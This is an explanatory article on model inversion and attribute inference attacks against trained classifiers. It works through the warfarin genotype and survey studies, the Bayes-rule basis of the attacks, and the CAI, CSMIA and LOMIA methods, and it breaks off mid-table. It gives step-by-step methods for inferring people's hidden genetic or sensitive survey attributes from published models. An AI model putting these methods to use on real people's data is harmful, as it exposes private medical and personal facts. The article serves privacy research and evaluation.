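# Model inversion and confidence-based attribute inference: what trained models reveal about people's hidden attributes

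## What is the attacker trying to learn, and from what?

Model inversion and confidence-based attribute inference are privacy attacks on machine-learning models. The attacker knows part of a person's record and uses access to a trained model to guess something else in it that the person has not disclosed, such as a genetic variant or the answer to an embarrassing survey question. "Model inversion" can also refer to an attack that starts with a person's name and produces a picture of a face.

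A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to a set of examples, called the training data. Here, each example is usually one person's record, with some facts about the person (attributes, or features) and an outcome that the model should learn to predict. Once trained, the model can run without the examples, so its owner can keep the records private while publishing the model or letting customers query it over the internet for a fee. Medical researchers, for example, often share a patient database only with colleagues but publish the resulting model in a journal. The worry is that the published model reveals part of the database's contents.

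### One patient's record

The first attack called model inversion involved warfarin, a drug that keeps blood from clotting. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves a risk of stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, account for part of the difference, so researchers have built models that predict a patient's dose from genotype, age, height, weight, race and other medication. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) asked whether an outsider could run such a model backwards to infer a patient's genotype.

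The patient in this example is invented, but her record has the same fields as the real dataset. She is in her sixties, 162 cm tall, weighs 60 kg and takes no other medicines. The attacker already knows these attributes, written v, and wants to learn her VKORC1 genotype, the sensitive attribute t, which can be G/G, A/G or A/A. Her class label, y, is the true outcome, meaning the dose on which she proved stable after some weeks of blood tests. The original model predicted the dose as a number, but to keep the example simple we use two classes, "low" and "high", and her label is "low".

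Given a complete record, the model returns a prediction and often a confidence score for each class, such as 0.7 for "low" and 0.3 for "high". The prediction is normally the class with the highest score. It can differ from the person's label because models make mistakes.

The attacker can make a guess before using the model. In the warfarin data, guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype for every patient is right about 36% of the time. This guess uses the marginal prior, which is how common each value is across everyone. An attacker with better background knowledge can instead use the conditional prior, which is how common each genotype is among people who share the patient's known attributes. Genotype frequencies vary with ancestry, so the conditional prior can give a much better guess.

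It also matters how much of the model the attacker can see. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart made the usual distinction between black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, and white-box access, where the attacker can download a description of the model. For the decision trees in their study (models that sort people through a series of yes-or-no questions), this description included the number of training records on each branch, which ordinary queries did not reveal.

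*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's output, points out that researchers call a service "black-box" whether it returns only a label or the full gradient, meaning how the output shifts with each input. An attacker can learn nearly as much from the gradient as from the model's parameters. For the attacks on the warfarin patient, the first thing to check is whether the service returns confidence scores or only a label.

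### Five different goals

Guessing the patient's genotype is one of several things that somebody might attempt with the model.

| Goal | What the attacker starts with | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | The model, one person's known attributes and usually the true label | The missing attribute: her genotype is A/A |
| Typical instance reconstruction | The model and a class label | A representative input for that class, such as a face for a named person |
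| Membership inference | The model and a complete record | Yes or no: the record was in the training data |
| Distribution inference | The model and, usually, data for training comparison models | A fact about the population, such as the share of patients with A/A |
| Training data extraction | The model, usually one that generates text or images, and some prompts | Stored records, sometimes word for word |

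The attacker's position in membership inference is nearly the reverse of that in attribute inference, though the two are easy to confuse. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) describes the basic form, in which the attacker already has the whole record, including the genotype, and wants to learn only whether it was in the model's training data. To do this, the attacker trains a second model to recognise how the target model's predictions differ between records it was trained on and records it was not. Learning that someone's record was in the training data can itself harm them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where membership reveals that a person has the disease.

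Distribution inference (NIST's main term is "property inference") seeks a property of the training data as a whole, not of any individual. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) describes the standard method, in which the attacker trains many models, some on data with a certain property and some on data without it, then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart and applies it to the target model. The result can still hurt individuals. An attacker who learns that low-dose patients mostly carry A/A can apply that to the woman in the example, whether or not she was in the training data.

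Extraction depends on memorisation. An attacker prompts a language model with words that might precede something private, generates many continuations, and then uses membership inference to pick out the ones that occurred in the training data. Kiribuchi and colleagues list a sixth attack, data reconstruction, which recovers particular training examples from a model's parameters or internal representations. It is not in the table because it yields much the same thing as extraction, an actual training record.

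### How one name came to cover two attacks

The 2014 warfarin paper used "model inversion" to mean attribute inference, in which the attacker used the model and some background on a patient to predict a genetic marker. A 2015 paper by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used the term for two different attacks. In one, the attacker knew a survey respondent's other answers and inferred whether the respondent had admitted to cheating on a partner. In the other, the attacker had only a person's name and a face-recognition model, and produced a recognisable image of that person's face.

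Two papers tried to clarify the terminology but used "model inversion" for different attacks. In *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues (2022) named the two versions "model inversion attribute inference" and "typical instance reconstruction", then used plain "model inversion" for the first. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) kept "model inversion" for reconstructing faces and called the other attack "attribute inference". Both papers test closely related attacks, so anyone reading both has to switch between the two meanings.

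Definitions still vary in 2026. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, separate attribute inference from model inversion because attribute inference recovers only some of a person's attributes. They credit the warfarin paper with introducing attribute inference, although that paper called it model inversion. Oksuz and colleagues count attribute inference as "partial inversion". *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines inversion broadly to include reconstructing sensitive training data or its representative features, while *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) defines it as reconstructing all or part of the training dataset. That last definition conflicts with NIST's account, in which model inversion yields representatives of a class and cannot directly reconstruct the training data.

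This confusion matters because a convincing reconstructed face is poor evidence that anyone's genotype is at risk. The face need not match any particular training photograph, and researchers typically judge it by asking people whether it looks like the person, whereas an inferred genotype is either right or wrong for one individual. Mehnaz and colleagues also argue that typical instance reconstruction is possible with any classifier that predicts well, because such a classifier must have learned what each class looks like. They did not find the same root cause behind attribute inference.

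From here on, "model inversion" means using a model and a known or chosen class label to infer features of the input. The term covers both attribute inference and typical instance reconstruction, and we name the specific one where the difference matters.

### The attacker usually needs the true label

Confidence-based attribute inference, as Jayaraman and Evans define it, uses the confidence score that the model gives to the correct class. The attacker therefore needs to know the correct class as well as the model's scores. For example, an attacker who does not know that the patient is stable on a low dose does not know which score to read.

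The other attacks in this family also require the target's true label. Mehnaz and colleagues list what each attack in their comparison needs, and all three that query the model need this label, including the Fredrikson attack, which weighs each candidate value by its prior. Only the two baselines that guess without querying the model do not need it. One of the three attacks is called "label-only", which means that the model returns a predicted label without scores, but the attacker must still know the true label.

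Other attacks start from the model's prediction rather than the true outcome. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a health app tells a user "insulin recommended", and someone who sees the message on a shared screen combines it with the user's age, sex and height to narrow down their body mass index. A prediction may be easier to obtain than the true outcome. It also carries different information, because it follows directly from what the user typed in, while the true outcome also reflects everything about the patient that the model misses.

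### Counting successes

Accuracy, the share of all guesses that are right, is often a bad way to score an attack on a sensitive attribute. Suppose that 200 people in a group of 1,000 have some sensitive value and 800 do not. Someone who has never seen the model can guess that nobody has it and get 80% accuracy without identifying any of the 200.

Two other measures show the failure. Recall is the share of the 200 whom the attacker finds. Positive predictive value (PPV), which many papers call precision, is the share of flagged people who really have the value. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four possible results, namely true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN):

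MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It runs from −1, always wrong, through 0, no better than chance, to +1, always right. When an attacker flags nobody or everybody the formula gives zero divided by zero, and by convention the score is 0. Here are four ways of attacking the same 1,000 people, the last two with invented results:

| Strategy | People flagged | Correctly flagged | Accuracy | Recall | PPV | MCC |
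|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the majority | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0% | undefined | 0 |
| Flag everyone | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 100% | 20% | 0 |
| Cautious attack | 100 | 60 | 82% | 30% | 60% | 0.33 |
| Looser attack | 250 | 100 | 75% | 50% | 40% | 0.29 |

The looser attack finds half of the people with the sensitive value, but its accuracy is still lower than that of the guess that finds none. Recall alone is no better than accuracy as a measure, since an attacker who flags everyone gets a perfect score. Mehnaz and colleagues criticize the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, for the same reason: it can also look good for an attacker who flags everyone.

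Some published attacks are no more accurate than always guessing the most common value. Fredrikson and colleagues warned of this problem in 2014, and it appeared in their own data. Always guessing the most common CYP2C9 genotype was right for about 75% of patients, and their attack could not improve on that accuracy. When Jayaraman and Evans compared four attribute inference attacks, always guessing the most common value matched or beat three of them in three of the four tests.

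The 2015 survey experiments show how much the choice of measure matters. One survey asked 553 people about steak and risk-taking, and the researchers kept the 332 who had answered both the steak question and the one about infidelity. The white-box attack predicted the infidelity answers with 86.4% accuracy, only slightly better than the 82.9% from always guessing "No". But its 100% precision and 21.1% recall mean that it correctly identified about 12 people who had admitted to cheating, with no false positives.

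In a second, much larger survey, the same attack inferred who had watched pornographic films, again with 100% precision but with only 0.7% recall. (Fredrikson and colleagues report accuracies for this survey of 80.3% for the attack and 82.0% for always guessing "No", but these cannot both describe the same people, because an attack without false positives can never be less accurate than guessing "No" for everyone.) The precision and recall imply an MCC of only about 0.08, close to chance, yet the attack exposed the answers of about twenty people. MCC measures how an attack does across a whole group, but an attacker who wants a few names and wants to be sure of them cares about PPV. Jayaraman and Evans therefore measure PPV over the 100 candidates whom an attack ranks highest and compare it with the PPV that imputation reaches without the model.

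## How does model inversion use a known label to recover an attribute?

Model inversion rests on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a guess when new evidence comes in. Here the evidence is the person's true label, y. An attacker who also knows the attributes v can work out how likely each possible value t of the sensitive attribute is:

Pr[t | v, y] ∝ Pr[t | v] · Pr[y | v, t]

The left side is the probability of t for someone with attributes v and label y. On the right, Pr[t | v] is the conditional prior, or how common t is among people with the same known attributes. Pr[y | v, t] is the likelihood, or how often people with those attributes and that value of t have the label y. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The attacker multiplies the two probabilities for each possible value of t, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1. Always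 picking the value with the highest result gives the lowest expected error rate possible with this information.

The conditional prior has to come from outside the model, for instance from a survey of genotype frequencies. The model can supply the likelihood, or something close to it, because it predicts the label from a full set of attributes.

A second invented warfarin patient is a man whose label is "high dose". According to the review *Being precise with anticoagulation to reduce adverse drug reactions*, several rare mutations in VKORC1 make people resistant to warfarin, so they need high doses. In this example, 10% of people like him carry such a variant, an unrealistically high figure that keeps the arithmetic easy. The attacker queries the model twice. The model's confidence in "high dose" is 0.80 with the variant filled in and 0.60 without it.

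| Candidate value | Conditional prior | Confidence in "high dose" | Product | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 12.9% |
| No variant | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 87.1% |

Knowing the label raises the probability that he carries the variant from 10% to 12.9%, so the best guess is still that he does not. (Had his label been "low dose", the probability would have fallen to 5.3%.) The label is weak evidence because most people like him need a high dose even without the variant. A high dose is only 0.80/0.60, or 1.33, times as likely with the variant as without. Since non-carriers outnumber carriers nine to one, that ratio would have to exceed 9 before "variant" became the better guess.

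This calculation treats the confidence score as the likelihood. That is right only if the scores match real frequencies, so that 80% of the people who get a score of 0.80 need a high dose. An overconfident model would make the attacker's numbers inaccurate.

### The 2014 algorithm

An attacker rarely has either factor in quite the form that Bayes' rule needs. For their warfarin attack, Fredrikson and colleagues assumed one who had the dosing model, the patient's stable dose, some of the patient's background, and the marginal prior of each attribute, which medical studies commonly publish. The attacker also had some statistics on how large the model's errors tend to be. The attack then goes as follows:

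1. List every complete record that fits what is known about the patient. If only the VKORC1 genotype is missing, there are three such records. If the attacker also does not know whether the patient has diabetes, there are six.
2. Run each record through the model to get a predicted dose.
3. Give each record a weight, which is the product of the marginal priors of all its attributes, multiplied by the probability of the patient's true dose given the predicted one.
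4. Add up the weights of all the records that share a genotype.
5. Choose the genotype with the largest total.

In symbols, the total for a value t is

score(t) = Σ π(y, f(x)) · p₁(x₁) · p₂(x₂) · … · p_d(x_d)

where the sum runs over the candidate records x that contain t. Here f(x) is the model's prediction, each p is the marginal prior of one attribute, and π(y, y′) is the probability that the true outcome is y when the model predicts y′. For a model that never made mistakes, the attacker could simply throw out every record whose prediction differed from the true dose and add up the priors of the rest. Real models do make mistakes, so a near miss has to count for something.

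In the slides for their talk, Fredrikson and colleagues illustrate this with a patient whose stable dose is 42.0. Three candidate records give predictions of 49.7, 42.0 and 39.2. The exact match gets a probability of 0.75, and the other two get 0.23 and 0.01.

The warfarin model is a linear regression, which adds up a fixed contribution from each attribute. It predicts the square root of the dose, and having A/A instead of G/G lowers that square root by about 1.70. For someone who would need 36 mg a week with G/G, the prediction with A/A is about 18.5 mg. If the patient's real dose is 19 mg, the prediction for the A/A record is close, while the one for the G/G record is 17 mg too high. To turn these errors into weights, the attacker assumes that the model's errors follow a bell curve. The width of the curve is the model's standard error, which researchers often publish with the model.

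*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) simplifies the attack for the case where only the sensitive attribute is missing. The attacker picks the value t that maximizes Pr[t] · g(y − f(v, t)), where g is the bell curve for the model's errors. The formula omits the priors of the known attributes because those attributes are the same in every candidate record. It is Bayes' rule with the marginal prior Pr[t] in place of the conditional prior Pr[t | v], and the model's typical error in place of the actual spread of doses among people like the patient.

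The attack has to list every candidate, so it is practical only when there are few of them. Two unknown yes-or-no answers require four queries, and each further answer doubles that number. For a photograph with about 10,000 unknown pixels, the list is impossibly long, so reconstructing faces required a different method.

### When attributes are not independent

The attacker would need the joint distribution, which describes how common each full combination of attributes is, to apply Bayes' rule exactly. The marginal priors do not determine this distribution. If 30% of patients are Asian and 30% have A/A, these could be the same people or entirely different ones.

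Fredrikson and colleagues chose a joint distribution using the principle of maximum entropy, which picks the distribution that adds the least information to what is already known. When only the marginals are known, that is the distribution in which all attributes are independent. The frequency of any combination is then the product of the separate frequencies, which is the product used in step 3. Taken literally, the assumption makes even a patient's dose independent of the genotype, so only the model links the two.

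Under this assumption the algorithm is optimal, meaning no other use of the same information would give fewer expected errors. But the guarantee depends on the assumption, and the researchers noted that it is easy to construct populations in which the marginals provide little information and the attack does badly.

The assumption is false for VKORC1 and race. *Being precise with anticoagulation to reduce adverse drug reactions* reports that the A version of the gene has a frequency of about 0.92 in Asian populations, 0.40 in Caucasian populations and 0.13 among African Americans. If people inherit their two copies independently, about 85% of Asian patients have A/A, 15% have A/G and fewer than 1% have G/G. But across the whole warfarin dataset, the three genotypes are roughly equally common, at 36.7%, 33.9% and 29.4% in the figures used by *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via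 Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022).

Suppose an Asian patient's dose is twice as likely with A/G as with A/A. With the marginal prior, which barely distinguishes the genotypes, the attacker guesses A/G. With the conditional prior, A/A starts out almost six times as likely as A/G, and it is still nearly three times as likely after the attacker accounts for the dose. The attacker knows the patient's race in both cases, and the model takes race as an input, but the model uses it only to adjust the dose, and nothing in the algorithm connects race to genotype.

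Jayaraman and Evans call independence "a very strong assumption" and recommend replacing the marginal prior with the conditional one. Lantz (2016), a co-author of the warfarin paper, agrees in his thesis, *Machine Learning for Risk Prediction and Privacy in Electronic Health Records*, that attributes are usually not independent, but argues that an attacker who has only the marginals cannot do any better. This is a fair defence, but an attacker could look up genotype frequencies by population in the medical literature.

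### What the attack recovered from the warfarin model

The data came from an international consortium that collected warfarin patients' records at 21 sites in nine countries. The records are public, with names removed, and Fredrikson and colleagues used them as a stand-in for the many similar datasets that are private. After dropping patients with a missing genotype, they fitted the dosing model to 2,644 patients (the training set) and held back another 853 (the validation set). They then ran the attack on every patient under two assumptions about what the attacker knew besides the stable dose: either only age, race, height and weight, or everything except the two genotypes.

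Always guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype is correct for 36% of patients. With full background knowledge, the attack was correct for up to 22 percentage points more. A separate model that the researchers trained on the real genotypes, specifically to predict VKORC1, did only about 5 points better than the attack. So someone with the dosing model could infer a patient's VKORC1 genotype nearly as well as someone who fitted the same general kind of model to the original data.

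For CYP2C9, where the attack did not beat the 75% baseline, a model trained for the purpose did no better.

Lantz's thesis gives exact figures for a variant of the attack that leaves out the prior for the genotype and relies only on how well each candidate fits the dose. The table includes the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well an attack ranks people who have a genotype above people who do not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, however rare the genotype is.

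| Genotype | Attacker's background knowledge | Accuracy, training patients | Accuracy, validation patients | AUC, training patients | AUC, validation patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKORC1 | Age, race, height, weight | 53.2% | 51.9% | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| VKORC1 | Everything but genotypes | 57.7% | 55.0% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| CYP2C9 | Age, race, height, weight | 40.9% | 41.0% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| CYP2C9 | Everything but genotypes | 51.7% | 52.2% | 0.71 | 0.76 |

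Leaving out the prior makes little difference for VKORC1, because its three genotypes are about equally common, but it matters much more for CYP2C9. Without the prior, accuracy for CYP2C9 is far below the 75% from always guessing the most common genotype, but the AUC shows that the attack picks up some information about who has the rarer ones. When Lantz put the prior back in, accuracy returned to about 75% and the AUC dropped to 0.54, so the attack was mostly guessing the common genotype. An attacker who wants to find carriers of a rare genotype may therefore do better without the prior, despite the lower overall accuracy.

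Part of the contrast between the genes comes from biology. VKORC1 accounts for about 27% of the variation in stable dose, according to the review *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*. For CYP2C9, early estimates among Europeans ranged from 6% to 19%, and *Pharmacogenomics of CYP2C9* reports that the figure tends to be lower in other groups, where the relevant variants are rarer. The dose is therefore weaker evidence about CYP2C9, and it also has to outweigh a much stronger prior.

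The attack worked slightly better on the patients whose records were used to train the model. For VKORC1, accuracy was 3 percentage points higher on the training set than on the validation set, and AUC was 0.04 higher. The difference is probably real, since Fredrikson and colleagues repeated the comparison over 100 other splits of the data and still found that the attack did better on training patients on average. Releasing the records, even without names, would be far worse for those patients. Lantz found that an attacker with the raw dataset could look up the VKORC1 genotype of at least 97% of them, but did little better than the 36% baseline on anyone else.

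Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, argue that the 22-point gain overstates the leak from the model because it uses the wrong baseline. They reason that a dataset cannot violate the privacy of someone who is not in it, so whatever an attacker can infer about the validation patients is legitimate statistical inference. Only the extra 3 points on training patients could then count as a leak. They call this negligible and conclude that the attack should not be regarded as a vulnerability.

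This seems right about what patients risked by contributing their records, which was very little, but it is less convincing about the effect of publishing the model. A validation patient whose genotype an attacker guesses correctly has still lost some privacy, and the attacker was right about 55% of these patients, compared with 36% for the simplest guess. The 36% baseline is weak, however, because an attacker who knows a patient's race could beat it without using the model.

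### Decision trees and the confusion matrix

In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues adapted the attack to decision trees that other people had published on BigML, a service for training and sharing models. A tree predicts a class rather than a number, so a bell curve no longer describes its errors. The adapted attack instead used the confusion matrix, which counts how often the model predicts each label for people with each true label. BigML displayed this table publicly, along with the marginal priors, even for models that users could only query.

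When only the sensitive attribute is missing, the attacker picks the t that maximizes

Pr[t] · C[y, y′]

where y′ is the label that the model predicts with t filled in, and C[y, y′] is the share of people with true label y for whom the model predicts y′. This is the form in which later papers usually test the Fredrikson attack.

The rule uses only the predicted label and ignores the confidence score, which can lose a lot of information useful to the attacker. For the man on a high dose, the model's confidence in "high dose" is 0.80 with the variant and 0.60 without it. Both are above one half, so the predicted label is "high dose" either way, and C[y, y′] is the same for both candidates, leaving only the prior to distinguish them. Assuming that 10% is also the marginal figure, the scores are in the ratio one to nine, the same as before the attacker queried the model. Bayes' rule, applied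 to the two confidence scores, raised the probability of the variant slightly, from 10% to 12.9%.

Even when the two predictions differ, the prior is hard to outweigh. Suppose the model predicts "high dose" only if the variant is present. The attacker will then guess "variant" for a high-dose patient if 0.10 × C[high, high] is larger than 0.90 × C[high, low]. With two classes, these two entries add up to 1, so the model must correctly label more than 90% of high-dose patients. If it is less accurate than that, the attacker will not guess "variant" for any of them.

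The confusion matrix also conditions in the wrong direction. The 2014 weight was the probability of the true outcome given the prediction, as Bayes' rule requires, but C[y, y′] is the probability of the prediction given the true label. The two weights can therefore favour different genotypes. A model might label 100 of 1,000 patients "high", 80 of them correctly, and label the other 900 "low", although 120 of those need a high dose. For a patient known to be on a high dose, the 2014 weight is 0.80 for a genotype that makes the model predict "high" and 0.13 for one that makes it predict "low". The confusion-matrix weights are 0.40 and 0.60, which favours the "low" genotype because the model misses most high-dose patients.

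### Counting the people on each branch

In the white-box version, the attacker also knows how many training records followed each path through the tree. The attacker keeps the paths consistent with the target's known answers and uses their counts, together with the marginal prior, to estimate how common each value of the sensitive attribute is among people with those answers. Suppose the known answers lead to a fork where the tree splits on whether the person has ever cheated on a partner. If nine training respondents went down the "yes" branch and one went down the "no" branch, the attacker has strong evidence that people who gave those answers usually said they had cheated.

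The counts therefore provide roughly what the black-box rule lacks, a prior that depends on the known attributes. The formula Fredrikson and colleagues print for this version does not contain the class label, so this version's advantage seems to come from the counts rather than from better use of the label.

They tested both versions on the two surveys described earlier, looking for people who had admitted to infidelity or watching pornographic films. One tree predicted how people like their steak cooked. The other predicted how happy people were in their marriage, using 16,127 responses to the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The last row of the table shows the results for a tree trained on the original data to predict the sensitive answer directly.

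| Method | Steak survey: precision | Steak survey: recall | Marriage survey: precision | Marriage survey: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box attack | 85.7% | 21.1% | 38.8% | 1.0% |
| White-box attack | 100% | 21.1% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Tree trained on the sensitive answer | 100% | 98.6% | 61.5% | 2.3% |

In the steak survey, the percentages imply that both attackers correctly flagged the same number of people, about 12, and that the only difference was two others whom the black-box attacker flagged wrongly. In the marriage survey, the black-box attacker flagged about 80 people, 50 of them wrongly, while the white-box attacker flagged no one wrongly. Recall on this survey was very low for every method, including the tree trained on the real answers, so the other survey questions are probably weak predictors of who watches pornographic films.

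A model of steak preferences can expose anyone's infidelity, most likely because the decision tree had partly memorized its few hundred respondents. To test how much being in the training data matters, the researchers trained 100 new trees on random halves of each dataset and compared results for people inside and outside the training half. Being in the training half raised precision by as much as 70% and recall by as much as 20%. In the warfarin study, which fitted a simple linear model to thousands of patients, the equivalent gap was a few points.

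The black-box attack performed poorly when Mehnaz and colleagues reran it on the marriage survey with their own models. Of the 15,235 people in the training data, 3,017 had said "yes" to the question about films. Against a neural network, the attack guessed "yes" for six people and was right about one. Against a decision tree, it also correctly identified very few "yes" respondents. The researchers attribute this to the marginal prior, which led the attack to guess "no" almost every time because about 80% of respondents had said "no".

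## How does confidence-based attribute inference work, and what does it leave out?

Confidence-based attribute inference (CAI) uses the person's label but no prior. The attacker tries each possible value of the sensitive attribute and keeps the one that gives the model the highest confidence in the true label. Jayaraman and Evans derived this rule by simplifying an older attack that used membership inference to guess attributes.

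### Starting from a membership test

A model usually fits the records in its training data better than it fits new ones. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* uses this difference in an attack often called the Yeom attack, after the paper's first author. The attacker completes the target's record with each possible value of the hidden attribute t and applies a membership test to each version. For a model that predicts a number, a version passes if the prediction is close enough to the true outcome, such as within the model's published standard error. If several versions pass, the attacker picks the value with the highest marginal prior. If none passes, the attacker makes no guess.

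In symbols, the attacker picks the t that maximizes

Pr[t] · M(v, t, y)

where M is 1 if the completed record passes the test and 0 if it fails.

For a classifier, the attacker can test whether the model's confidence in the true label is above a threshold. For the man on a high dose from the previous section, the model's confidence in "high dose" is 0.80 with the rare VKORC1 variant and 0.60 without it. With a threshold of 0.70, only the version with the variant passes, so the attacker guesses that he carries it. With a threshold of 0.50, both versions pass, and the attacker guesses "no variant" based on the prior. With a threshold of 0.90, neither passes. The difference in confidence therefore affects the guess only if the threshold falls between 0.60 and 0.80.

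On the warfarin data, this attack did better than both a simpler version that tests a single value picked at random and the bell-curve form of the Fredrikson attack. However, success here meant how much more accurate each attack was on training patients than on other people. A second test used film ratings from Netflix. The model predicted how each of 2,416 users had rated one film, based on which of 17,769 other films they had rated, and the attacker tried to infer whether a user had rated a particular one of those other films. The attacks had little success, probably because a single film among so many hardly changes the prediction.

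### Using the confidence score directly

*On Inferring Training Data Attributes in Machine Learning Models* (2019) listed attribute inference without a membership test as future work. Jayaraman and Evans took that step by removing the test and comparing the scores themselves. If V_y(v, t) is the model's confidence in the true label y when the attacker fills in t, then CAI picks the t that maximizes

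V_y(v, t)

and weighted CAI picks the t that maximizes

Pr[t | v] · V_y(v, t)

CAI uses the confidence score as the likelihood in Bayes' rule and omits the prior, which amounts to assuming that every value of the attribute is equally common among people like the target. Weighted CAI includes the prior. It gives the same answer as Bayes' rule if the attacker's prior is correct and the confidence score equals the true probability of the label for people with exactly those attributes. The second condition is strict, because a score of 0.80 can be right on average across everyone who receives it and still be wrong for men in their sixties with a rare variant.

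For the man on a high dose, CAI compares 0.80 with 0.60 and predicts that he carries the variant. Weighted CAI repeats the earlier Bayes calculation, compares 0.08 with 0.54, and predicts that he doesn't. Only 12.9% of high-dose men like him carry the variant, so CAI is right for 12.9% of them and weighted CAI for 87.1%.

CAI can still be useful, depending on what the attacker wants. Suppose 1,000 men have the same known attributes, 100 of them carry the variant, and the model's scores are exactly right. Then 80 of the carriers and 540 of the others need a high dose. CAI guesses "variant" for these 620 men and "no variant" for the 380 men on a low dose, because the model's confidence in "low dose" is 0.20 with the variant and 0.40 without it. Weighted CAI guesses "no variant" for everyone.

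| Method | Men flagged | Carriers found | Accuracy | Recall | PPV | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 620 | 80 | 44% | 80% | 12.9% | 0.12 |
| Weighted CAI | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0% | undefined | 0 |
| Flagging 620 men at random | 620 | 62 | 40.4% | 62% | 10% | 0 |

An attacker who drops the prior finds most of the carriers but also gets 540 false alarms. An attacker who needs to be right about one particular man should keep the prior. Someone who wants a shortlist for further investigation might prefer CAI, though the shortlist is only slightly better than a random one.

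Besides needing less information, CAI has the practical advantage of depending only on the order of the scores. If an overconfident model gave 0.99 and 0.90 instead of 0.80 and 0.60, CAI's guess would be the same. Such inflation can change weighted CAI's guess. With a prior of 45% for the variant, the correct scores lead it to guess "variant" (0.36 against 0.33), while the inflated ones lead it to guess "no variant" (0.45 against 0.50).

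Leaving out the prior can greatly reduce accuracy when an attribute has many values and one of them dominates. Jayaraman and Evans tried to infer race, which had seven possible values, from a model that predicted income from US census data. CAI was right for 6% of people, worse than picking one of the seven at random. Weighted CAI was right for 83%, and always guessing the most common race was right for 78%. CAI probably did so badly because the model's training data had few examples of the rarer groups, so filling those in changed the model's confidence the most. For gender, where the prior provides little information, CAI and weighted CAI were nearly equal at 63% and 64%.

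### Looking for one particular value

Jayaraman and Evans also adapted both rules for an attacker who wants to find people with a specific value, such as carriers of the variant. The attacker fills in that value for every candidate, scores each one by the model's confidence alone or by that confidence multiplied by the prior, and flags those with the highest scores.

This shortcut leaves out more than the original rules do, because the attacker never checks what the model returns for the other values. A person whose label is easy to predict therefore gets a high score whatever value the attacker fills in. For example, if the model's confidence in a man's true dose is 0.95 both with and without the variant, the attacker can't infer anything about his genotype from the dose, but he still ranks above the man with 0.80 and 0.60.

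Multiplying by the prior only partly solves this, because the score still lacks the final division in Bayes' rule. Another man with the same 10% prior might have scores of 0.50 with the variant and 0.05 without it. He has a 53% chance of being a carrier, but his weighted score is 0.05, so he ranks below the man with a 12.9% chance and a weighted score of 0.08. Querying the other values as well, and dividing each man's weighted score by the sum of his weighted scores for all values, would put the two in the right order.

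### An attack with three cases

Mehnaz and colleagues developed a similar attack separately, for an attacker who knows neither the priors nor the model's error rates. It dates back to *Black-box Model Inversion Attribute Inference Attacks on Classification Models* (2020), an earlier version of their paper. They call it the confidence score-based model inversion attack, or CSMIA. The attacker queries the model with each value of the sensitive attribute and compares the predicted labels with the true one:

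- If only one value gives the right label, the attacker picks that value.
- If several or all of them do, the attacker picks the one with the highest confidence.
- If none does, the attacker picks the value for which the model is least confident in its wrong prediction.

CSMIA is based on the idea that a model trained on the person's real record should be more accurate and more confident when the attacker fills in the real value. For the man on a high dose, both values give the right label, so CSMIA picks the variant, which has the higher confidence (0.80 versus 0.60). Like CAI, it is correct for 12.9% of such men.

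With two classes, CSMIA and CAI always agree. A prediction is right exactly when the true label's score is above one half, so if only one attribute value leads to the right label, that value also gives the label its highest score. If every prediction is wrong, the value that gives the wrong label its lowest score gives the right label its highest, because the two scores add up to 1.

CSMIA and CAI can disagree when the model has more than two classes. Suppose the model predicts a low, medium or high dose, and the patient's true label is "high". With the variant filled in, the model gives 0.55 to "medium" and 0.40 to "high". With "no variant" filled in, it gives 0.50 to "medium", 0.45 to "low" and 0.05 to "high". Both predictions are wrong, so CSMIA picks "no variant", where the model is less confident in its prediction. CAI picks the variant, because it makes the true label eight times as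 likely. CAI seems better founded here, since Bayes' rule doesn't use how the remaining probability is split among the wrong labels.

Jayaraman and Evans's accuracy figures fit this analysis. On the census data, where the model chose between two income classes, CAI and CSMIA were both 63% accurate for gender and 6% accurate for race. On Texas hospital records, where the model chose among 100 surgical procedures, CAI was 62% accurate for gender and 64% for ethnicity, compared with 59% and 60% for CSMIA.

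### When the model returns only a label

A service can hide its confidence scores, or round them or add noise to them. Mehnaz and colleagues therefore designed a label-only model inversion attack, LOMIA, which works in three steps:

1. Query the model for many people, filling in each value of the sensitive attribute, and keep everyone for whom exactly one value gives the right label. Assume that this value is the person's real one.
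2. Train a second model, the attack model, on these people. Its inputs are the known attributes and the true label, and its output is the sensitive attribute.
3. Apply the attack model to everyone else.

LOMIA can thus guess the genotype of the man on a high dose even if the service returns "high dose" for both genotypes. It bases the guess on a pattern among other people, for whom changing the genotype did change the predicted label.

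LOMIA needs less output from the model than CSMIA but far more background information. CSMIA can target a single person, whereas LOMIA requires the true labels and known attributes of a large group. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz, 2025) describes the LOMIA attacker as needing the non-sensitive attributes of the entire target dataset.

| Method | True label | Predicted label | Confidence score | Prior | Error statistics |
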